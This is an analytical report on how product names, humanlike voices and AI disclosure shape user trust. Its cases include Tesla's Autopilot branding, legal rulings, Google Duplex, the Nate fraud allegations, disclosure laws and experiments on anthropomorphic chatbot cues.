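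Tesla is not the only source of confusion. MIT researchers and the market research firm J.D. Power asked 4,000 car owners to pick the definition of an automated vehicle from a list of seven. Streetsblog USA (2021) reports that 55% chose neither of the two acceptable answers. When people are this unsure what "self-driving" means, a product's name can more easily shape what they expect.

### A talking car in a simulator

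An experiment that General Motors funded came closer than surveys of names to showing whether a cue changes how people feel in a moving car. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, recalls in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that carmakers at the time worried people would trust automated cars too little. For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley had 100 people use a driving simulator in one of three ways. Some drove an ordinary car, others sat in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Everyone later went through a crash that the researchers had programmed to be unavoidable.

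People who rode with Iris trusted their car more than those whose self-driving car had no name or voice. They also stayed calmer during the crash, judging by their heart rates, and put less blame on the car and those responsible for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust*. The two self-driving cars drove identically, so the extra trust came from Iris's name and voice rather than from any better evidence of its ability.

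The finding on blame is the opposite of what betrayal aversion would predict, since a failure should hurt more when the car seems to have a mind. But no driver could have prevented this crash, so Iris hadn't really let anyone down. A crash caused by Iris's own mistake would have been a better test, and might well have reversed the result.

The experiment bears on Autopilot only indirectly. The researchers changed the name, gender and voice together, so any one of them could account for most of the effect. "Iris" is also a personal name, while "Autopilot" is closer to a job title. The researchers also treat calm passengers as a good result, which is true for a car that needs no supervision. But a Level 2 car relies on the driver for safety, and a relaxed driver may be slower to take over.

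### Following a robot that had just got lost

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that people kept trusting a robot after watching it fail. A wheeled robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of the 26 participants in the main experiment, the robot went straight there. For the other half, it first took them into the wrong room and drove in circles. While each participant was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The participant came out to find the robot pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back, away from the marked door they had come in by.

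All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

The researchers then tested what it would take for people to ignore the robot. Five new participants saw it break down on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it was broken. All five still followed it in the emergency. In a second variation, the robot stayed where it had broken down, and four of the five participants went where it pointed. In the last variation, the robot pointed into a dark room with furniture across the doorway. Two of the six participants squeezed past the furniture, two stood beside the robot until someone fetched them, and only two left by the door they knew.

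All thirteen participants followed the robot, but a result like that would arise about a quarter of the time even if one person in ten would normally refuse. The follow-ups had only five or six people each, so they provide little more than anecdotal evidence. Participants may also have guessed that a university would not let them come to harm, or assumed that a robot in an experiment was there to be followed. By contrast, in the same researchers' earlier simulated evacuations, with more than 1,000 participants in all, most people abandoned a robot after a single mistake. Smoke and a real corridor may account for the difference, since people under pressure have less time to weigh what they saw earlier. But the experiment can't confirm this, because it had no group that faced the same choice without the alarm.

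The robot's label is relevant to Autopilot because it identified guiding people out of emergencies as the robot's job. Robinette later wondered whether parents would leave their babies with a robot labeled "child-care robot". Every participant saw the same label, so the experiment can't show how many would have followed an unlabeled robot. It also provides little evidence about how people respond to a machine they have used for a long time, since participants had known the robot for only a few minutes.

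In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot sent people one way while a crowd went another. Participants were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained itself. As with Iris, the explanations affected people's trust without making the machine any better at its task.

### A good name and a run of uneventful drives

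A driver learns about Autopilot from its name once, and from its driving every day. A simple model with invented figures shows how the two might combine. Suppose a driver's first impression is worth *k* drives of experience, in which the driver imagines one dangerous error. After *n* real drives without an error, the driver's estimate of the error rate is

1/(*k* + *n*).

A driver who hears a modest name might start with *k* = 20, and so expect one error in 20 drives. A more impressive name might give *k* = 100. If the true rate is one error in 200 drives, the driver who hears the impressive name begins to over-trust the car after 100 uneventful drives, and the other driver after 180. At that rate, about 61% of drivers would complete 100 drives without an error, and about 41% would complete 180.

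In this model, the name determines how soon drivers start to over-trust the car and how many do so before an error lowers their trust. With a more modest name, over-trust would start later, but smooth performance would still lead many drivers to it.

The model probably overstates how rational people are, because it assumes that an error would make them more cautious. In 2019, Bloomberg surveyed 5,000 owners of Tesla's Model 3, and hundreds described dangerous behaviour such as braking for no reason, veering or failing to stop for a hazard. According to a Bloomberg excerpt on Slashdot, more than 90% of owners still said Autopilot made them safer, including most of those who had found fault with it. They may have been right, if they caught the errors and the system helped them the rest of the time. But Tesla buyers who chose to answer questions about their cars are not a neutral sample, and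 the survey could not establish whether they were safer.

After the first fatal Autopilot crash it studied, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that over-reliance on the system and a lack of understanding of it could lead to death, according to a letter from Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety (2019). A clearer name can help drivers understand the system, but it does much less for a driver who already understands it and has stopped watching because nothing ever goes wrong. Software users similarly stop reading approval prompts after enough harmless ones.

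Drivers using Autopilot need monitoring, and Tesla long did this by checking for hands on the wheel and warning the driver if it found none. This is weak evidence of attention, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen its checks, but kept the Autopilot name. The federal road-safety regulator had concluded that the existing checks might not prevent misuse.

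### California's case against the two names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". F&I and Showroom's *California DMV Accuses Tesla of Exaggerating Hands-free Driving Software Capabilities* (2022) reported the accusations in August 2022, but the DMV dates the accusations in the case to November 2023.

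Tesla's main defence was that it had told drivers the truth. According to Fortune (2023), its website described both features as "intended for use with a fully attentive driver", and the owner's manual gave similar instructions. The company also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do in future, and that no reasonable consumer could think otherwise. The DMV replied that fine print does not excuse a prominent, misleading name, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

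In Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019), IIHS's president agreed that the manual clearly called the steering a "hands-on feature" but said that the message had not reached everyone. People see a product's name every time they use it, but most rarely open the manual. Friends and passengers who borrow the car and have never seen the manual still see the name.

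Tesla's other publicity made the manual even less persuasive. One promotional video opened with a statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself". According to InsideEVs' *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Autopilot software, later testified that Tesla had staged the video and that the system could not then do what the video showed. Anyone who had seen it would have reason to take the name "Autopilot" literally.

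An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. According to Electrek, the judge found that "Autopilot" was ambiguous and that Tesla had used the ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge also rejected the argument about future ability, because Tesla had written its claims in the present tense.

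The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV accepted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed there would be no suspension.

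Four days earlier Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. The company objected to being labeled a false advertiser and argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused about whether the cars needed a human driver, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. It also pointed out that the DMV had known about one of the two names since 2014 and the other since 2016. The suit appears undecided.

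Accounts differ on whether Tesla's product names confused its customers. Tesla said in December 2025 that no customer had come forward with a problem, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. But a DMV witness had told the hearing that owners did complain, according to Newswav's *Tesla faces ban from selling cars in California*. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, adds that a poll by Tesla's own expert found roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. If that figure is right, the names leave many drivers unsure how closely they need to watch the road.

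A separate case shows how hard it is to prove which claims misled which buyers. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla buyers could no longer sue as a class because there was no evidence that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

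### The Benavides verdict

Tesla won its first trials over Autopilot crashes. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a woman's claim that the system had steered her into a central reservation, and another California jury cleared the company over a fatal crash after its lawyer argued that a person must have turned the wheel. Those cases were about whether the car had malfunctioned, while a 2025 trial in Miami was also about what the driver had come to expect of it.

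On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for anything in front of it.

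According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*, the families' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that the name Autopilot itself showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, because the system only helped with parts of driving. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the families, said such claims can encourage complacency. Tesla answered that Musk's remarks about driverless cars were about the future. It blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

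In August 2025 the jury gave Tesla 33% of the blame. Tesla owed about $243 million, including roughly $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and by then Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot cases, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026). They argued that very large penalties discourage useful inventions, and asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the punitive damages to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million.

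The verdict is poor evidence about the name's effect, because the jury heard about the name, Musk's statements, the car's design and the driver's conduct, and gave a single percentage for Tesla's share of the blame. McGee's testimony fits two explanations equally well, since a driver can learn to expect braking from the word "Autopilot" or from a car that has braked every time so far.

### The same system under another name

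Dutch regulators approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving in April 2026 but stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving". In early October, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla began selling the system across Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes that Tesla's American website kept the old name.

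The new name describes what the driver is buying much better. But Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that the German web page is otherwise close to a translation of the American one. Tesla still promises there that the car will drive almost anywhere under supervision, and the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

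The change makes it possible to measure how a name affects real drivers, which none of the surveys or experiments did. Researchers could compare Europeans who first subscribed shortly before the change with those who subscribed shortly after it, and record how often each group looked away from the road. If the name matters mainly at the start, the two groups should differ most in their first weeks and then grow more alike as they complete more uneventful drives. Comparing Europe with the United States would not work well, because the Dutch regulators approved a more restricted version of the software than Americans use.

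## Google Duplex and Nate: products that misstated who was acting

Google Duplex and Nate misled people about whether a person or a machine was doing the work, whereas drivers who took the name "Autopilot" too literally still knew that a machine was steering. Duplex, which Google demonstrated in 2018, phoned businesses in a voice that listeners took for a person's. Nate, a start-up founded at about the same time, sold a shopping app that supposedly completed purchases by itself. According to US prosecutors, contractors in the Philippines were filling in the orders by hand.

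### A caller that said "um"

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings on stage of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. In one call, which Scientific American transcribed, Duplex asked for a booking at noon. The receptionist said the nearest free slot was 1:15, and Duplex asked if there was anything between 10 and, "uh", 12. The receptionists clearly didn't know they were talking to software.

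Duplex's "ums" filled the gaps while the software worked out what to say, as Leviathan and Matias explained in *Google Duplex* (2018), the company's announcement. People in Google's user studies found conversations more natural with them. Someone who says "hello?" expects an instant answer, so Duplex sometimes replied using a faster, less reliable method, usually with more hesitation. Some of the "ums" therefore reflected real uncertainty in the software, but a listener would have thought a person was unsure.

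The voice also made Duplex seem able to do much more than it could. Google had trained it separately for each kind of task. It could book a table or a haircut, or ask about holiday opening hours, but it could not hold a general conversation. A receptionist who thought the caller was a person would expect it to handle any ordinary question.

The conference audience cheered. Zeynep Tufekci, a well-known critic of technology companies, called the cheering and the deception "horrifying", according to Montgomery's *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. In its original announcement, Google had called transparency important but had not promised that Duplex would identify itself. After the criticism, Google said that Duplex would ship "with disclosure built in", but it would not say whether Duplex would identify itself as a machine, a recording or something else.

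Google had changed the script by the first public test that summer. The Daily Herald's *Why Google's new AI assistant tells you it's a robot* describes reporters taking turns answering the phone at a hummus restaurant near Google's headquarters. The caller introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service" and said it would record the call. Scott Huffman and Nick Fox, the executives in charge, said they had made the change after experts argued that people should be able to consent before talking to a bot.

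Google kept the "ums", and Huffman said people were more likely to hang up without them. He also said Duplex now succeeded in four out of five calls. The reporter asked why Google didn't make the voice sound robotic, so that people would slow down and speak more deliberately. Huffman replied that Google would rather disclose that the caller was a machine and still fit in with how people normally work.

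When Google Duplex announced that it was a machine, its humanlike voice gave listeners a conflicting agency cue. In a 2019 booking, the restaurant manager Jin Park heard the announcement and then asked whether the party included any children. The voice answered, "I'm actually booking on behalf of a client, so I'm not too sure." Park still said afterwards that it was "like a real person talking".

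### How many of the calls people made

Park's booking was one of four that reporters made for The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). People in a call centre placed the calls for the other three. In one of them, a waiter named Jimmy Tran answered a call from "Google Assistant" and heard a man with an Irish accent, who laughed and said that he was not a robot. Tran later described the voice as "perfectly human". The caller ID had suggested a machine when a person was speaking, the reverse of the year before, when receptionists had mistaken a machine for a person.

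Google told the newspaper that people started about 25% of Duplex calls, and that a person stepped in at some point in about 15% of the rest. The share of calls that ran without any human help was therefore about

0.75 × 0.85 = 0.64.

By Google's figures, software handled almost two-thirds of Duplex calls alone, which contradicts the newspaper's conclusion that people still largely operated the service. Four bookings are too few to show that Google was wrong, especially as two were at the same restaurant. Google said it used people when it wasn't sure that a business took reservations, or when it suspected the user was a spammer.

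Google had partly disclosed the call centre's role. On the day of the demonstration, Leviathan and Matias wrote in an engineering post that Duplex could pass unusually complex tasks to a human operator. But the stage presentation left this out, and far more people hear about a demonstration than read an engineering post. Similarly, far more people hear the name "Autopilot" than read the correction in Tesla's manual.

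Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that 99% of calls were fully automated. The rise from 64% probably overstates how much the software had improved at booking tables, because by then Duplex was also phoning businesses to check their opening hours, which is easier, and Google counted all the calls together.

Duplex continues as a feature of Google Search that phones shops to ask about stock, prices and promotions. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, describes an upgrade that uses Gemini models to choose which shops to call and what to ask. Each call opens with a statement that it comes from an automated system, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*, and a business can opt out by telling the caller to stop. However, the user only answers a few questions and later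 receives a summary by text or email (Google, 2025), so they would not be able to tell a misheard price from a correct one.

### Nate's hidden workforce

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018 and marketed its app as a way to buy from any online shop with a single tap. A shopper buying trainers would press "buy", and AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that the app could do this "without human intervention" except in a few unusual cases.

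The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that Nate's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors say that Nate bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the software never completed purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did the work instead. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, allegedly restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff the figures were a trade secret.

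Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, adds that Saniger allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% and assured one investor that Nate was "an intelligent machine" and not a bot. In late 2021, when the workers could not keep up, he allegedly had engineers build the sort of bots he had been disparaging. Nate also allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. Investors who tried the app would then have become more confident in it without becoming better informed. Using a system normally corrects the impression its marketing gives, but it cannot if the company arranges what the tester sees.

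Prosecutors charged Saniger in April 2025 with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also filed a civil case. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and was released on a $250,000 bond. In June 2026 the allegations were still unproven and both cases were at an early stage, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November.

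### What each deception got wrong

The receptionists in the Duplex recordings wrongly believed that a person was calling. They might have been right about everything else, since the call was a real attempt to book a table and the system could agree on a time. Their mistake affected how they treated the caller, including how polite and patient they were and what they felt free to say.

If the allegations are true, Nate's customers were wrong about how much the software could do on its own, but they may still have judged the service well. Suppose, for illustration, that the workers completed 95% of orders correctly. A shopper who had used the app for months would rightly expect 95% of orders to go through, so their trust in the service would be well calibrated. But they would credit the software for that success rate, and so trust it far too much.

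A user's mistake about who is acting becomes harmful when the company changes how it does the work. Suppose Nate had replaced its contractors, without telling anyone, with software that got 60% of orders right. If a success saves 10 minutes and an unnoticed error wastes 60, as in the earlier example of an unsupervised agent, the average order would go from saving 6.5 minutes to losing 18. The app would look the same, but the shopper's months of good experience would be evidence only about the contractors, who no longer handled the orders.

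Hidden workers also affect privacy. Someone might let software process an order for medicine or underwear but mind a stranger reading it. Duplex raised this problem too, because a diner who asked Google's software to book a table might not have realised that a call-centre worker could handle the request.

### What disclosure does to a conversation

Google's success rate doesn't show how many people hung up because Duplex announced itself. The best-known experiment on the effect of disclosure is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive tightly scripted sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

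For example, if inexperienced workers sold to 5 customers in 100, an undisclosed chatbot would sell to about 20, similar to an expert. It would sell to only about 4 if customers were told at the start of the call that it was a chatbot.

Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, which fits Sundar's machine heuristic. The effect of disclosure was weaker among customers who had used AI before and when the chatbot disclosed its identity later.

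A more recent experiment found a much smaller loss from disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a chatbot phone 11,000 truck drivers who used a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Interjections and filler words, much like Duplex's, made drivers more likely to respond, kept them talking longer and made them more inclined to accept an order, with gains of 5.6% to 26.9% across these measures. They also offset some of the harm from disclosure.

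The 11% figure measures responses, and the 79.7% figure measures purchases. The calls also differed because a dispatcher's call may bring a driver paid work, while a sales call asks the customer for money. People probably care less about who is calling when they want what the caller is offering. Familiarity with AI may also explain part of the gap, but its effect can't be separated from that of the different settings in these experiments.

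Chatbots may not match skilled callers at every task. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied phone calls to people who had fallen behind on loans and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, though, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. A count of same-day sales would miss such lasting effects. Because the study compared AI with human callers, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from borrowers knowing or guessing that a machine was calling.

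Labels on written posts can instead raise trust. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, showed Chinese high school students social media posts with replies from AI bots. A short label after the account name, "AI social bots", raised trust in the bots compared with no label. A longer version, which added that a large language model powered the replies, slightly lowered it. For news posts with AI-generated images, even the short label reduced trust. With 60 students across three groups, these findings are tentative, but they are evidence against the claim that disclosure always puts people off. The study did not test phone calls in which a stranger asks for something.

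### The cost of knowing

The argument against disclosure is that it leads people to reject a good service out of prejudice. Luo and colleagues take roughly this view, contrasting customers' poor opinion of the disclosed chatbot with its "objective competence". *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, calls the prejudice "speciesism", a preference for humans over machines.

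This argument is strong for a call like Duplex's. If a restaurant manager hangs up on a machine trying to book a table for two, the diners lose their reservation, the restaurant loses a sale, and nobody benefits. The argument is much weaker for sales calls, because a chatbot can be good at selling without leaving the customer better off. Some customers may have found it easier to refuse once they knew there was no person to disappoint.

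A rough calculation shows what is missing. In the example of 100 customers, disclosure prevents about 16 purchases. Suppose that a good purchase is worth $30 to the customer and a regretted one costs $50. If *g* is the share of those purchases that would have been good, the average value of each to the customer is

30*g* − 50(1 − *g*) = 80*g* − 50.

This is zero when *g* is 62.5%, or 10 of the 16. Disclosure costs customers money overall when *g* is higher and saves them money when it is lower. Researchers can't tell which is true from purchase rates alone. They would also need to know how many buyers returned the product, complained or bought again.

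The calculation also omits the choices people can make when they know a machine is calling: whether to accept the recording, how much to reveal and whether to ask for no more calls. People also show each other goodwill that they would not show software. The journalist who tested Duplex had once used an email scheduling assistant called Amy. A secretary who had dealt with it asked the journalist to wish Amy happy holidays, and the journalist had to explain, awkwardly, that Amy was a robot. The secretary had not knowingly chosen to be kind to a program, though the harm was slight.

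Late disclosure is a poor compromise. It protects sales because it comes after much of the persuasion, when the customer has less left to decide. A company that believes customers are prejudiced against a capable chatbot can let them find out how good it is. Disclosure has a weaker effect on people with experience of AI, which suggests that this would help.

The Portuguese brief recommends telling customers that they are talking to a bot before the conversation begins, then giving the bot humour, emojis and a personal touch. This is better than hiding the machine, and it resembles what Google did with Duplex. But emojis don't make the bot more competent, so while they may correct under-trust in a bot that works well, they will also help a bad one sell.

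### What the law requires

When Google changed Duplex's script, Congress and the California legislature were considering bills to require such disclosure. California passed its bill in 2018, and two later laws go further.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | Companies and campaigners must not use an online bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
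| California's companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Operators must say that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

The 2019 law covers only bots on websites and apps, so ordinary phone calls like those in the Duplex demonstration appear to fall outside it. It also applies only when someone intends to mislead people about both the bot's identity and the content of its messages. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

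SB 243 applies regardless of the operator's intentions. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that a business uses only for customer service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default, at least every three hours, remind the user that it is not human and suggest a break. Repeated reminders make sense for a product that people talk to for months, particularly when a chatbot persona can claim to be real mid-conversation.

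Article 50 is the broadest of the three because it covers most AI systems that talk to people, whatever they are for. It requires disclosure by the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that softened the loss of sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The exception for obvious cases depends on what a reasonably well-informed and observant person would notice, so a chat window called "AI assistant" may need no further notice, while an AI voice that says "um" on the phone almost certainly does. EU lawmakers gave some existing systems a few more months to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but didn't delay the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

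### What a truthful label leaves out

All three laws address the mistake that Duplex's first listeners made. The laws would not have helped Nate's customers, who already believed that they were using AI. A company that passes off human work as a machine's can comply with all three, because they only require it to disclose the use of a machine.

Other laws cover exaggerated claims about software. The case against Saniger is based on what he told investors, so a conviction would punish fraud against them but do little directly for shoppers. In 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000, over AI abilities they advertised but did not have. False-advertising rules can also protect customers, as they did in California's case against Tesla, but a regulator generally has to find the claim and show that it was misleading. If a company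 makes no claim about its software's autonomy, the regulator may have nothing to challenge.

The label "AI" also covers systems that act with very different degrees of independence. Two online shops might both have chatbots that introduce themselves as AI assistants. One chatbot writes up refund requests for staff to approve, while the other issues refunds and closes accounts on its own. Both shops have told the truth, but a careless remark about closing an account is much riskier with the second chatbot. Customers need to know what a chatbot can do without staff approval so they can judge how carefully to speak.

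Other parts of the EU AI Act require some of this information. Makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to describe the system's abilities and limits to the organisations that use it. Most shopping and booking assistants are not in that class, and organisations that receive a description need not pass it on to the person talking to the system.

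A fuller notice can be short. The shop with the more independent chatbot could add, "I can issue refunds and close accounts without a member of staff approving it." Nate could have told shoppers that its staff might complete their orders. The experiments on sales and freight calls tested only whether people knew they were dealing with a machine, so they don't show how such a sentence would affect trust. It might put off some people who now accept a plain "AI" label, but it would give them a better basis for deciding whether to accept the product.

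## Chatbots that say "I": experiments on human-like wording and voice

A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI and still write "I", use a first name or answer in a friendly voice. Duplex, for example, kept its "ums" after it began to identify itself as automated. Critics worry that such cues lead people to trust language models too much. Researchers have tested this by giving people nearly the same system with and without a human-like cue. The cues usually make a model seem more human, but they affect trust much less consistently. Their effect on trust seems to depend largely on whether they also make the model seem more competent.

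### The word "I" and the sound of a voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 that varied two cues separately. A simulated language model replied either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard speech found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one context.

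The voice raised people's estimate of the system's accuracy, even though reading an answer aloud doesn't make it more accurate. The talking car Iris had a similar effect on trust. But Cohn and colleagues' accuracy ratings are opinions, so they don't show that people who hear a voice check fewer answers.

In a second experiment, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the same cues on 1,530 American adults from four generations. Speech again made the system seem more human-like and more accurate, while "I" had no overall effect. Members of Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less than older people did and found it less competent, less human-like and less conscious. However, the researchers found no sign that the cues affected the generations differently.

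The voice was randomly assigned, so it caused the difference seen between voices. The gap between generations is only a correlation, because age can't be randomly assigned and younger people may differ in how much they have used chatbots. The generations also differed in which answers they would check elsewhere, with Baby Boomers more likely to verify answers about medication and health disorders and Gen Z more likely to verify answers about cooking.

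Chatbots say "I" so often that the word may have little effect. Someone who has read it in hundreds of replies learns nothing from reading it again, and may even find "the system" odder. Heyselaar similarly suggested that people no longer seem to be polite to desktop computers because the computers have lost their novelty. If familiarity has also weakened the effect of "I", removing it from today's chatbots would do little to reduce over-trust.

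### Describing a product as a mind, a tool or a companion

Companies also make a product seem to have agency by how they describe it. *From AI to probabilistic automation* tested this with eight pairs of invented products, including recommender systems and online health diagnostics. The researchers wrote two short pitches for each product, one human-like and one plain. The human-like pitches used four kinds of language: verbs of thinking such as "know" and "decide", verbs of independent action such as "monitor" and "choose", biological metaphors such as "neural", and verbs of conversation such as "tell".

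Each of the 954 participants, most from South Africa and the UK, saw one product in a pair with its human-like pitch and the other with its plain one. They chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give users better output, or both. If human-like wording raised trust, participants should have chosen the product with that wording more than half the time, but overall they did not. The combination of product and wording seemed to matter more than the wording alone, and people often explained their choices by the stakes or by saying they had picked the lesser of two evils.

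The experiment is a reasonable but imprecise test of whether agentic wording sells a product. Someone who would never accept an online diagnosis will pick the less alarming of two health products, however they are worded. Because the researchers randomised which product got the human-like pitch, such preferences shouldn't bias the result, but they do make a small effect harder to detect. Participants also never used the products, so the result is weak evidence about trust after the first conversation.

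In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described what they are good for. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

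The companion video led people to attribute more of a mind to the models. Its viewers rated the models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and their emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Both ratings were 0.53 points higher, which could mean that people judge minds along a single dimension. But the video may have raised two separate beliefs at once, since it presented the models as having intentions as well as being good company.

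The companion video did the most to suggest a mind, but people who watched it trusted the models' output less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). The other two groups fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the companion video lowered trust, the tool video raised it, or both.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to see whether the videos changed what people do. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious model called Theta and then chose between two answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. For example, one response said people could scuba dive at a sunken city and then said the authorities had banned diving there. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by about two percentage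 points, which was not statistically significant.

The machine video, which explained how a model produces text, did seem to make viewers more alert to visible faults without lowering their trust in responses that looked sound. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85% when a response was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. Among people who had watched the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%.

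But a consistent response can still be wrong. Participants agreed with 80% of Theta's incorrect answers and 71% of its correct ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Looking for contradictions protects users only when an error is visible in the text, and current models can give wrong answers that read well.

### A more human-like chatbot in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat in their own languages with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The chats lasted about four minutes and covered everyday subjects such as food. When a questionnaire asked about consciousness, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious. When an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how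 well it understood their point of view and 23% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, so the 75% figure is probably due in large part to the questionnaire raising the subject.

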